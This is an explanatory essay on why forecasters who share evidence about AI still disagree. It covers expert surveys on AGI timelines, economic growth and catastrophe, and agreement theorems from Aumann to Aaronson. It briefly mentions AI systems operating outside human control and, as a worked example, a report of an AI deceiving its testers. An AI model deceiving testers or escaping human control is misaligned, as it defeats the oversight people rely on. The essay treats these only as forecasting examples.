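# Whether shared evidence makes rival forecasts about AI converge

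## What is being forecast and what convergence means

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern when AI systems will reach certain abilities, how much those abilities will change economies and military power, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Forecasters disagree widely, even though many of them have read the same studies and used the same systems. Some have argued with one another for months in organized projects without ending up close. This is puzzling because it seems that people who reason well from the same evidence should reach similar answers. We can use a little probability theory to state that expectation exactly and see where it goes wrong.

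### The forecasts in dispute

Most of the published figures come from surveys of domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts are people the organizers choose for their knowledge of the subject, here usually AI scientists, company employees, policy researchers or economists. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) gives that title to people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Neither credential is strong evidence that someone can forecast the world in 2050, because the experts know the technology but mostly have no scored record, and the superforecasters earned their record on questions with much nearer deadlines.

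The date people argue about most is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do the mental work people do. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about it in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute counted a system as AGI only if it was on sale, outperformed a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

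American national security practitioners gave a far earlier date. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 of them, conducted between the end of April and mid-July 2026, in which the median best guess was 2032. But the question concerned "AGI-like" systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, with no condition on cost and no 90th percentile to beat. The researchers also recruited through professional networks, and they warn that people who already think AI is important may be overrepresented. The eighteen-year gap between the two medians therefore reflects differences in opinion, in wording and in who answered, in unknown proportions.

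The percentages in the two surveys are also easy to confuse. The panel's median expert put 25% on AGI by 2039 if it comes before 2100, and multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly 20%. That figure describes one typical person's uncertainty. In Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, by contrast, 80% is the share of people who expect AGI-like systems by 2035, each of whom may be quite unsure. The panel's question was whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which is strictly a question about what panelists will say. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discuss how the institute had to revise one report after a reader objected to how it had presented answers to a question worded this way.

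*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates what AI can do from what it would change more carefully. It describes three states of AI in 2030. In the slow state, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate state, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid state, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists in the study, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026, gave the rapid state a 14% probability on average. Their median forecast for annual US growth out to 2050 was 2.5% all things considered and 3.5% in the rapid state. That extra percentage point would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050. But their 80% range for growth in the rapid state ran from 1% a year, which is near stagnation, to 7%, which no rich country has sustained in modern times.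 An expert panel surveyed in June and July 2026 gave somewhat higher forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of 5% growth in 2050 for advanced economies as a whole if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more.

Military power depends partly on who will have the best AI systems, and foreign-policy specialists are almost evenly divided on this question. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% of respondents to a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expect only a few actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035. The other 54% expect this ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups.

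Forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how many deaths the question requires. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 about an event, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive (over 800 million) die within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The same experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 to an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The security practitioners were asked about more than 10 million deaths before 2050, and 26% of them put the probability at 10% or higher. They also estimated the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, a question that requires no deaths. Their median was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Because they all answered the same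 question, this spread is much better evidence of real disagreement than differences between answers to different questions, though people may have pictured "outside human control" differently.

### How a forecaster should update

The rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20% is odds of 0.25. A person's probability before taking in a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

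$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that some company will hand all its AI research over to AI systems by 2030. Then a company demonstrates a system that finishes a month-long research project without help. Ana thinks the chance of seeing such a demonstration by now would be 60% if the handover is going to happen by 2030 and 20% if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and her probability from 20% to 43%.

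One can check this by counting. Ana thinks the claim is true in 20 of 100 possible futures and false in the other 80. The demonstration occurs in 12 of the 20 and in 16 of the 80. After she sees it, only those 28 futures remain, and the claim is true in 12 of them.

Ben starts at 2%. He accepts Ana's likelihood ratio of 3 without argument, applies the rule correctly, and ends at about 6%.

### Why people with the same evidence still disagree

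Ana and Ben have both seen the demonstration and agree about what it means, but their forecasts are 43% and 6% because they started from different priors. Their forecasts could also have differed because only Ana knew of the demonstration, which is a difference in information, or because they interpreted it differently, which is a difference in likelihood ratio. If Ben thinks that companies stage demonstrations whether or not their systems are any good, his likelihood ratio is close to 1 and he stays near his prior of 2%.

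Sharing evidence removes only differences in information. Those differences are still substantial, since AI companies know things about their unreleased systems that outsiders don't. If forecasters differed only in information, talking should bring them to agreement, because ideal reasoners with the same priors cannot knowingly disagree, as the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. But sharing evidence doesn't change people's priors. It can even create a disagreement, when two people with the same prior assign different likelihood ratios to the same new fact.

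The panel's written explanations contain what looks like a real case of a fact known to both camps pushing their forecasts in opposite directions. The institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Shortly before, Anthropic had chosen to withhold its Mythos model from general release. Forecasters who expected early restriction took this as evidence that dangerous abilities had arrived. Others argued that it made early restriction less likely, because governments have less reason to step in when companies hold back voluntarily.

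It is hard to measure how much of the actual disagreement is of this kind, but Karger and colleagues tried to do so for economic forecasts. Each person gave forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, along with a probability for each scenario. This let the researchers estimate how much of the variation in long-run forecasts came from different views about the pace of AI and how much came from different views about the effects of a given level of AI. Most of it came from views about effects. Forecasts also differed more within each group of respondents than between groups, so the dispute is not mainly between economists and AI people. If this is right, a year of shared test results on AI abilities would leave most of the economic disagreement unresolved, because those results are mainly evidence about pace.

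Brandt and Segal offer a similar explanation for the split over who will build frontier AI. They suggest that one side expects better systems to keep requiring more data and computing power, which only a few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make strong systems small and cheap. The article does not test this interpretation of the split result. If it is correct, news of a very expensive new model would probably reinforce both views, since one side sees the expense as permanent and the other as temporary.

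### Measuring convergence

Forecasts converge when the distance between them shrinks. One can measure that distance in percentage points, by subtracting one probability from the other, or in odds, by dividing one person's odds by the other's. The two measures can give very different results. Ana and Ben were 18 points apart before the demonstration and 37 points apart afterwards, but Ana's odds were about 12 times Ben's both before and after, because both of them multiplied their odds by 3.

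In general, when two people read a piece of evidence identically, the ratio between their odds cannot change, however strong the evidence. The gap in percentage points can grow for a while, but it will eventually shrink if there is enough such evidence. After five more pieces of evidence, each independent of the others and as strong as the first, Ana would be at 99.5% and Ben at 94%. They would be only six points apart, but their odds would still differ by a factor of 12. If the odds ratio falls, something else has happened. For example, one person may have learned what the other already knew or changed how she reads the evidence.

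Which forecasters are further apart can depend on the measure. In a 2023 project, people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. A skeptical group started with a 0.1% probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and a concerned group started with 25%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives these figures in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In percentage points, the gap between the two groups was about 25, smaller than the 60 between the lower and upper quartiles of the security practitioners on loss of control. In odds, the gap between the groups was larger, a factor of about 330 compared with 17 between the quartiles.

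Percentage points are the natural measure when a decision depends on expected losses, and odds are the natural measure of how much evidence separates two people. If the skeptics had moved from 0.1% to 1% and the concerned group had not moved, the gap would have narrowed by less than one percentage point, but a tenfold rise in a risk of extinction could easily change what a person is willing to permit. Of the security practitioners, 35% said society should accept less than a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for the benefits of leading in AI.

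Forecasters can converge on a wrong number, and if one who is right moves halfway toward one who is wrong, they agree more but the first becomes less accurate. Karger says of the experts and superforecasters in the same interview that "they might both be wrong". Forecasts can be scored only once the answer is known, which for a catastrophe by 2100 will be too late to be useful. Shorter-term questions give some idea of the risk that forecasters agree on a wrong answer. The panel forecast how long a software task, in hours of human expert effort, AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos. Any moderately better model in the remaining months would make all three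 medians too low.

### Why rival states should care

Governments also act on forecasts, whether or not they write them down. In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that many conflicts come from how leaders perceive their situation and each other's intentions, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues extend his argument to what leaders believe about AI. In their survey, 54% of respondents thought AI will raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, but all of them were based in the US, so the survey doesn't directly measure opinion in Beijing. Analysts at the bank JPMorganChase write that the two countries have different theories of how to win the competition, with the US relying on the most capable systems and China on adoption and on building AI into physical industry. Governments with such different expectations may value the same limit on AI very differently,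 and in some models of bargaining that alone can prevent a deal. They also have more difficulty exchanging evidence than forecasters on a panel do, because much of what each side knows about its own systems is secret, and revealing it could forfeit the advantage that the talks are about. Yet Brandt and Segal report that foreign-policy experts consider an agreement between these two countries the most likely route to binding rules on AI.

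## Why ideal reasoners who start alike cannot knowingly disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen. Aumann considered the mathematics trivial once the definitions are in place, so most of the result's content is in the definitions.

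Aumann's "prior" includes more than a starting probability for the claim, such as Ana's 20% or Ben's 2%. It is a probability for every possible state of the world, where a state specifies both whether the claim is true and what evidence each person sees. Two people with a common prior therefore agree on the claim's starting probability and on how probable any piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. If Ana and Ben had both started at 20% but given the demonstration different likelihood ratios, they would not have had a common prior.

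A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows the other knows it, each knows the other knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. In the same way, two people's forecasts become common knowledge if they tell each other their numbers and trust each other.

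### Information as a partition

Suppose the world is in exactly one of nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and Ana and Ben now have the same prior. Ana knows only which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. Ben knows which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Each person's division of all the states into non-overlapping groups is their information partition, and they can't tell apart states in the same group.

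An event is a set of states. The event {3,4}, for example, happens if the true state is 3 or 4. Suppose the true state is 1. Ana knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and the event happens in one of those three, so her posterior is 1/3. Ben knows only that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the event happens in two of those four, so his posterior is 1/2.

Partitions also give an exact test for common knowledge. Ana knows a fact if it is true in every state of her group. Starting from the true state, we repeatedly add every group, Ana's or Ben's, that overlaps with the states collected so far. Aumann showed that a fact is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every state collected this way. In this example, Ben can't rule out state 4. If 4 were true, Ana couldn't rule out 5 or 6. If 5 or 6 were true, Ben couldn't rule out 7 or 8, and if 7 or 8 were true, Ana couldn't rule out 9. The process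 reaches all nine states, so before Ana and Ben talk, they have no common knowledge about which state is true.

### The proof

The common set consists of all the states that the chain can reach. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's posterior is *p* and Ben's is *q*.

1. Ana's posterior is *p* in every state of the common set, because anything that is common knowledge is true throughout it.
2. The common set consists of whole groups from Ana's partition. If it contains one state of a group, the chain brings in the rest.
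3. The event makes up a fraction *p* of each of those groups, so it makes up a fraction *p* of the whole common set. (If a third of the pupils in every class wear glasses, a third of the school does.)
4. The common set also consists of whole groups from Ben's partition, so by the same reasoning the event makes up a fraction *q* of it.
5. The event can't make up two different fractions of the same set, so *p* = *q*.

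The last step needs the common prior. If Ana and Ben gave the states different probabilities, they would measure the event's share of the common set differently, and each could be right under their own probabilities.

Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. Ana knows which of {a,b} and {c,d} holds, Ben knows which of {a,b,c} and {d} holds, the event is {a,d}, and the true state is a. Ana's posterior is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Ana knows Ben's is 1/3 because a and b are both in his group of three. Ben knows Ana's is 1/2 because it would be 1/2 in any state. But Ben thinks the state might be c, in which case Ana wouldn't know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1, so he doesn't know that she knows it.

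If Ana and Ben now say their numbers aloud, the disagreement disappears, although each already knew what the other would say. After Ben says 1/3, he knows that Ana can rule out d. If the state were c, she would now be sure that the event was false and would say 0. She says 1/2 again, so Ben rules out c and moves to 1/2.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging numbers

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that if two people with a common prior take turns announcing their current posterior probability of an event, they will eventually agree, provided the number of states is finite. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. Neither needs to mention any evidence.

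In the nine-state example, with Ana speaking first and state 1 true, the conversation runs as follows.

| Speaker | Announces | States consistent with everything said so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 1 to 6 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1 to 4 |
| Ana | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |

Ana would have said 0 in states 7, 8 and 9, so her first announcement rules those out. Ben would have said 0 in states 5 and 6, so his 1/2 rules those out too. Ana then repeats 1/3, which rules out state 4, because in that state she would have combined her group {4,5,6} with Ben's 1/2, concluded that the state was 4, and said 1. Ben therefore moves to 1/3. From then on their posteriors are equal and common knowledge.

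The conversation has to end because each announcement either lets someone rule out some states or changes nothing, and a finite list of states can shrink only so many times. When nobody can rule out anything more, the posteriors are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies.

Aumann gives an example closer to ordinary forecasting. Ana and Ben toss the same coin, whose bias they don't know, and at first they think every bias is equally likely. Ana's one toss comes up heads and Ben's comes up tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other made a single toss, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If they instead make four tosses each, and Ana gets three heads and Ben gets one, their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3. But if neither knows how many tosses the other made, Ana can't tell whether Ben's 1/3 comes from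 one toss or from many, and she has to rely on her prior for how many he was likely to get. They may need to exchange probabilities several times before they agree. Forecasters are usually in this second situation, since they can't tell from a probability of 30% how much evidence is behind it.

### Agreeing and still missing the truth

In the nine-state example, Ana and Ben both end at a probability of 1/3, and the event is false. This isn't a flaw in the procedure, because even if they had told each other everything, they would have known only that the state was 1, 2 or 3, and 1/3 would still have been the right probability.

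The procedure can also end before they have pooled all their information. Suppose Ana and Ben each look at a different fair coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Ana sees heads. Ben's coin is as likely to show heads as tails, so she says the probability of a match is 1/2. She would have said the same if she had seen tails, so Ben learns nothing about her coin from her answer. He says 1/2 for the same reason. Their posteriors are then equal and common knowledge, so the procedure ends, even though they could have settled the question by telling each other what they saw.

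Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, in the sense that they depend on exact coincidences in the probabilities. Suppose both people know that Ben's coin lands heads 51% of the time. Ana now says 51% if she sees heads and 49% if she sees tails, so Ben can infer her coin from her number and knows the answer. But this works only if people state their probabilities exactly and listeners treat small differences as meaningful. Real forecasters round, and both 49% and 51% become "about half". So if a panel of AI experts all give 30%, their combined evidence may still support a different number. They may do better to exchange reasons and data than numbers.

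### How much they have to exchange

The 1982 proof guarantees that the conversation ends, but it could end after a million years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that this might be why honest people disagree. In the work that became *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), he found that the suspicion was mostly wrong. Say that two people want their probabilities to be within ε of each other, and will accept a chance δ that they are not. If they have a common prior and take turns announcing their probabilities, the number of messages they need is at most

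$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^{2}}$$

Two ideal reasoners who start alike need at most 64 messages to bring their estimates within 25 percentage points of each other three times out of four. They need at most 1,000 to come within 10 points nine times out of ten, and at most a million to come within one point 99 times out of 100. These limits don't depend on how much either person knows.

The proof tracks the average, over all possible states, of the square of the latest probability announced. This average rises as the probabilities move away from the middle and toward 0 or 1. Whenever the two people have at least a chance δ of being more than ε apart, the next message raises the average by more than δε². The average can't go above 1, so this can't happen more than 1/(δε²) times. Aaronson also showed that people don't need to announce exact numbers. They can just say whether their probability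 is higher than, lower than or about the same as that of an imaginary listener who has heard only the conversation. The limit on the number of messages then depends on ε and δ in the same way, though the constant in his proof is 3,072, which he did not try to reduce.

This is less encouraging for forecasts of AI catastrophe than it looks. The bound is in percentage points, and people at 0.1% and 25% are already within 25 points of each other. Distinguishing 0.1% from 1% requires a much smaller ε, and the result then guarantees agreement only within a million messages or more. Also, δ is a probability under the shared prior, so the result means that two such people would expect, before they talk, to end up close. As Aaronson remarks, people in real arguments generally don't expect that.

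The updates can also take a long time to compute. The running time of Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power doesn't depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε and δ of 10%, that exponent is about a billion, and he calls the method impractical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of this computation by requiring only calibration, a weaker condition than perfect Bayesian reasoning. Calibration means roughly that events someone gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The paper's limits on the length of the conversation are similar to Aaronson's, and a computer can run its procedures in practice. But calibration is a property of many forecasts with known answers, so it suits two parties who predict the same kind of thing every day and is hard to apply to a single question about 2100.

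Newer work shows that the amount of communication needed to agree depends on what people want to agree about. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies people who exchange opinions about the best action, without giving probabilities. In some problems they can solve well with little communication, they may still need arbitrarily many bits to reach agreement this way. The value of agreeing also falls exponentially as problems require more communication.

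### Whether lasting disagreement is dishonest

If 64 messages are enough to bring two people roughly into agreement, it is odd that people who have argued for months remain far apart. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) conclude that most such disagreement is dishonest. By this they mean that it comes mainly from people breaking standards of reasoning that they hold others to, not that people are lying.

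Their argument begins by showing that little of Aumann's setup is essential. If it is common knowledge that Ana's estimate is at least as high as Ben's, the two estimates must be equal. Ana and Ben don't have to be certain that the other is honest or that they heard each other correctly, since small doubts allow only small differences. They can even have many biases, if some part of them corrects for those biases, the way a sensible chief executive discounts reports from unreliable staff. The common prior is the only condition that can't be relaxed.

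Real arguments are also predictable in a way that slow communication can't explain. Nearly everyone can tell beforehand which way an opponent will disagree. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, for example, can correctly announce that a more worried person will respond with a higher number. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that people with common priors can never publicly predict the direction in which someone will disagree with them. In an example of Aaronson's, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Alice says 90%. If they have a common prior, Bob's next estimate averages 90% over all the cases in which the conversation would have gone this way. It may be 85% or 95%, but it shouldn't reliably be lower than 90%. Alice may privately be able to guess which it will be, just as Ana in state 1 can work out that Ben will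 answer her 1/3 with 1/2.

Cowen and Hanson think the best explanation is that each person has a prior that favors himself. People are influenced by chance things, such as their mood or how they first heard of a subject, and each believes without much evidence that he is better than others at resisting them. They cite a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. (Aaronson notes that 94% could logically be better than average, but he assumes that the professors would have said the same of the median colleague.) People criticize self-serving beliefs in others, so by their own standards they shouldn't hold such beliefs themselves. Cowen and Hanson deliberately avoid the question of whether priors may reasonably differ at all, which the next section discusses.

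They also try to estimate how many people meet the standard. If one in ten thousand of two million academics did, and each had a thousand long conversations with random colleagues, there should be about ten pairs who no longer have self-favoring disagreements. They know of no such pairs, apart from those in cult-like or fan-like relationships. I think this is weak evidence, partly because ten pairs among two million people would be easy to overlook. They admit the matter is hard to determine.

 

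Aumann noted that some people respect each other's opinions and still disagree heartily, and he thought this might be evidence that rational people don't always have the same prior. He didn't think this conclusive, because people may also suspect one another of systematic bias. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, likewise report that disagreements persist even when they are commonly known. Predictable disagreement doesn't show which explanation is right. As Cowen and Hanson acknowledge, people whose priors differ should fully anticipate their disagreements, so even honest people could disagree predictably.

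A more surprising reply is that a record of a conversation can never prove that the speakers were irrational, unless one announces a probability of 0 or 1 and the other doesn't agree at once. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 2023) proves that for any other finite series of announcements, one can construct a common prior and a pair of partitions under which both speakers reason perfectly. In one of its examples, one person says 75% three times while the other answers 25% twice and then agrees.

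This reply is correct but doesn't help much with long disputes. In that example, a conversation that runs this way has a prior probability of only about 1%. By the reasoning in Aaronson's proof, two people with a common prior have at most a 4% chance of staying at least 50 points apart through a hundred announcements. One such dispute could be bad luck, but if most disputes look like this, there must be another explanation.

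Other replies are about how far people fall short of the ideal. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, discuss groups in which any member can act alone on a judgment about the common good. They point out that the obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard for honest probabilities to become common knowledge, and that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing and joint deliberation. Geanakoplos (2021) compares the ideal reasoner to Sherlock Holmes and most real people to Dr. Watson, who takes signals at face value and often fails to notice when something doesn't happen. Watson would have failed in the nine-state example, where Ben reaches the right answer only by noticing that Ana did not say 1. People can make this kind of reasoning error without being dishonest or believing themselves superior.

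Cowen and Hanson therefore have good reason to say that lasting disagreement shows that some condition has failed. Their case that the failed condition is usually honesty is much weaker, because it relies on surveys of how people rate themselves rather than studies of particular disputes.

### The conditions

When informed people still disagree after talking, at least one of these conditions has failed:

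- They have the same prior, and so agree about how probable each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.
- They are forecasting the same event, which the respondents to the two AGI surveys were not.
- They have considered the same possibilities. Someone who has never thought of a particular way for AI to cause a catastrophe can't learn about it from another person's percentage.
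- Each gives an honest estimate, and doesn't shade it to please an employer, win the argument or seem moderate.
- Each trusts the other to be honest and to reason well, and knows that the other returns this trust. If Ana puts Ben's 2% down to wishful thinking, she has no reason to move toward it.
- Each has some idea of what the other's number could rest on. A forecast of 43% from someone at an AI company may reflect unpublished test results or a hunch.
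- Each updates correctly, and also draws conclusions from what the other did not say.
- They exchange enough. A panel that shows its members the group's median once has sent them a single message, and probably a rounded one.

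## How the same evidence can leave reasonable people apart

People who forecast AI catastrophe don't have a common prior, so Aumann's theorem gives them no reason to expect agreement. How far apart they stay depends on how different their priors are and on whether they read new evidence the same way. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that by the end of the 2023 project with skeptics and a concerned group, the median skeptic gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave 20%. Both groups had by then spent weeks on each other's arguments, so we can treat these figures as realistic priors for the next piece of evidence.

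### Evidence that both sides read the same way

The skeptic's 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012 and the concerned participant's 20% is odds of 0.25, so the concerned participant's odds are 208 times the skeptic's. As they update on evidence, that factor stays the same if both accept the same likelihood ratios, but the gap in percentage points changes a lot.

| Likelihood ratio | Skeptic | Concerned | Gap in points |
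|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 2.4% | 2 |
| 1 (no new evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

Alarming evidence drives the two forecasts apart at first. The gap peaks at 87 percentage points, when the likelihood ratio is about 58, and closes only when the evidence is overwhelming. Reassuring evidence brings them together immediately, because both move toward zero. A few quiet years could therefore bring the forecasts much closer in percentage points without either side persuading the other.

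If each piece of evidence doubles the odds, the concerned participant needs 9 pieces to reach 99% and the skeptic needs 17. The gap is about eight pieces for any probability they both have to reach.

Forecasts also varied widely within each group, ending between 0.0001% and 2% among the skeptics and between 2.4% and 55% among the concerned. The most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant nearly agreed, but the odds given by the most and least worried skeptics differed by a factor of about 20,000, compared with 208 between the group medians. Someone at 0.0001% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million to reach 50%. The researchers had recruited people whose forecasts were below 1% or above 10%, so the clean division into two groups comes partly from the recruitment.

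Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups' forecasts were connected to beliefs that have little to do with AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. Both are reasonable readings of history, but the groups disagree about which precedent applies to AI, and a new test result is unlikely to settle that.

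### Whether opinions merge in the long run

According to an old argument, different priors shouldn't matter for long. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability above zero will eventually learn it, provided the evidence is informative. Two people who both learn the truth will agree, wherever they began. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962. Suppose two people watch the same endless stream of observations, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Then each can be certain in advance that their predictions about the rest of the stream will converge.

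The condition about zero is easy to meet, at least formally. Even the lowest initial forecast in the 2023 project, 0.0000001%, was above zero. But the theorem guarantees only that opinions merge in the limit, not by any particular time, so a forecaster who is eight or twenty pieces of evidence behind may not catch up before the question is settled.

Blackwell and Dubins's result concerns predictions about the stream of evidence itself, such as how often AI systems will fail a certain test. People can agree about all of that and still disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which would happen at most once and too late for anyone to learn from it. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in an earlier tournament, in 2022, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. The systems that produce the evidence also keep changing,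 and part of the dispute is whether test results from today's systems carry over to much more capable ones.

Savage's argument also requires that people know how the evidence depends on the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, studied what happens when they are slightly unsure. Two people watch an unlimited series of signals of two kinds and want to know which of two states of the world is true. In the standard model, each person is certain how often each kind of signal would appear in each state. Acemoglu and colleagues instead let each person give at least a little probability to every possible frequency.

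Suppose testers run the same safety test on AI systems indefinitely, and Ana and Ben want to know whether advanced AI will be dangerous. Ana is nearly sure that the systems will misbehave in 30% of runs if advanced AI will be dangerous and in 10% if it won't. Ben is nearly sure the rates are 35% and 10%. He starts with a 2% probability of danger, and the observed rate settles at 30%.

Ana is now almost certain of danger. Ben must choose between two explanations he thought nearly impossible: either AI is dangerous and the rate is 5 points lower than he expected, or it is safe and the rate is 20 points higher. If his probabilities for surprises fall off as fast as a bell curve, the smaller surprise is far more probable, and he ends up agreeing with Ana. If they fall off with the square of the distance instead, the 5-point surprise is only 16 times as probable as the 20-point one, and Ben ends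 up about 25% sure of danger. More tests can't change his mind, since he already knows the rate exactly. Having been more confident in his expectations wouldn't help either, because both surprises would become less probable in the same proportion, leaving their ratio at 16.

The paper shows that, in general, any standard model in which agreement is assured can be modified, by adding as little uncertainty as one likes, so that both people are nearly certain they will end up significantly apart. Each is also nearly certain that he himself will learn the truth. Whether this disagreement arises depends on how quickly surprises become less likely as they get larger. In the paper's main example, agreement is fragile when these probabilities follow a power law and robust when they follow a bell curve.

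Acemoglu and colleagues also found that beliefs can be very close for a long time before they separate. In the example above, after 50 tests with 15 failures, Ben can't distinguish a rate of 30% from 35%, but he can see that it is not 10%, so his belief moves to about 97%. He needs a few thousand tests to notice that the rate isn't what he expected and begin to doubt that he understands the tests. Two forecasters who have been converging for years may therefore be in this middle period, before their beliefs separate.

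Their example of such doubt comes from arms control. Radioactive residue at one site in a country is strong evidence of a secret weapons program, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if inspectors find it everywhere, they will suspect their instruments or something in the local geology. People could respond similarly to reports of AI misbehaviour. A few reports would alarm most people, but if every system failed a test in the same way, some would reasonably conclude that the test was flawed.

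Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that learning justifies the assumption of common priors less well than economists generally suppose. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* calls for theories of learning to explicitly restrict people's initial beliefs, ideally based on experiments on how people think.

### Evidence that people read in opposite ways

Ana and Ben agreed that a higher failure rate was bad news, but people can disagree about whether some evidence about AI is good or bad news. Suppose both now start at a 10% probability of catastrophe and then see a published report that an AI system deceived its testers. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance of such a report in a given year if a catastrophe is coming and 20% if it isn't, so her likelihood ratio is 4. Ben thinks such reports come from companies that look hard for problems and admit to them, and that a world with such companies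 is more likely to be safe. He puts the chance of a report at 30% if a catastrophe is coming and 60% if it isn't, so his likelihood ratio is 1/2.

| Reports so far | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 3% |
| 3 | 88% | 1.4% |

Two people can start with the same odds on a forecast and, after three independent reports, hold odds that differ by a factor of 512 because they disagree about how strongly the reports support it. In Aumann's terms, they never had a common prior, since that would include agreement on how likely each report is if the forecast is true and if it is false.

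Ben's position sounds like an excuse, but there is a way to check. If a report halves his odds, the absence of a report has to raise them. By his own numbers, a year without any report has a 70% chance if a catastrophe is coming and 40% if it isn't, so such a year should raise his forecast from 10% to 16%. It should lower Ana's to 2.7%. Someone who finds both reports and their absence reassuring, or both alarming, is not applying Bayes' rule. It would be useful to ask forecasters before the year begins how much each outcome would change their forecast.

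*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people can rationally react in opposite ways to the same evidence, though psychologists have often treated such reactions as a clear sign of irrationality. In one of the paper's examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. The one who thinks Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the one who thinks Smith is playing black concludes the opposite.

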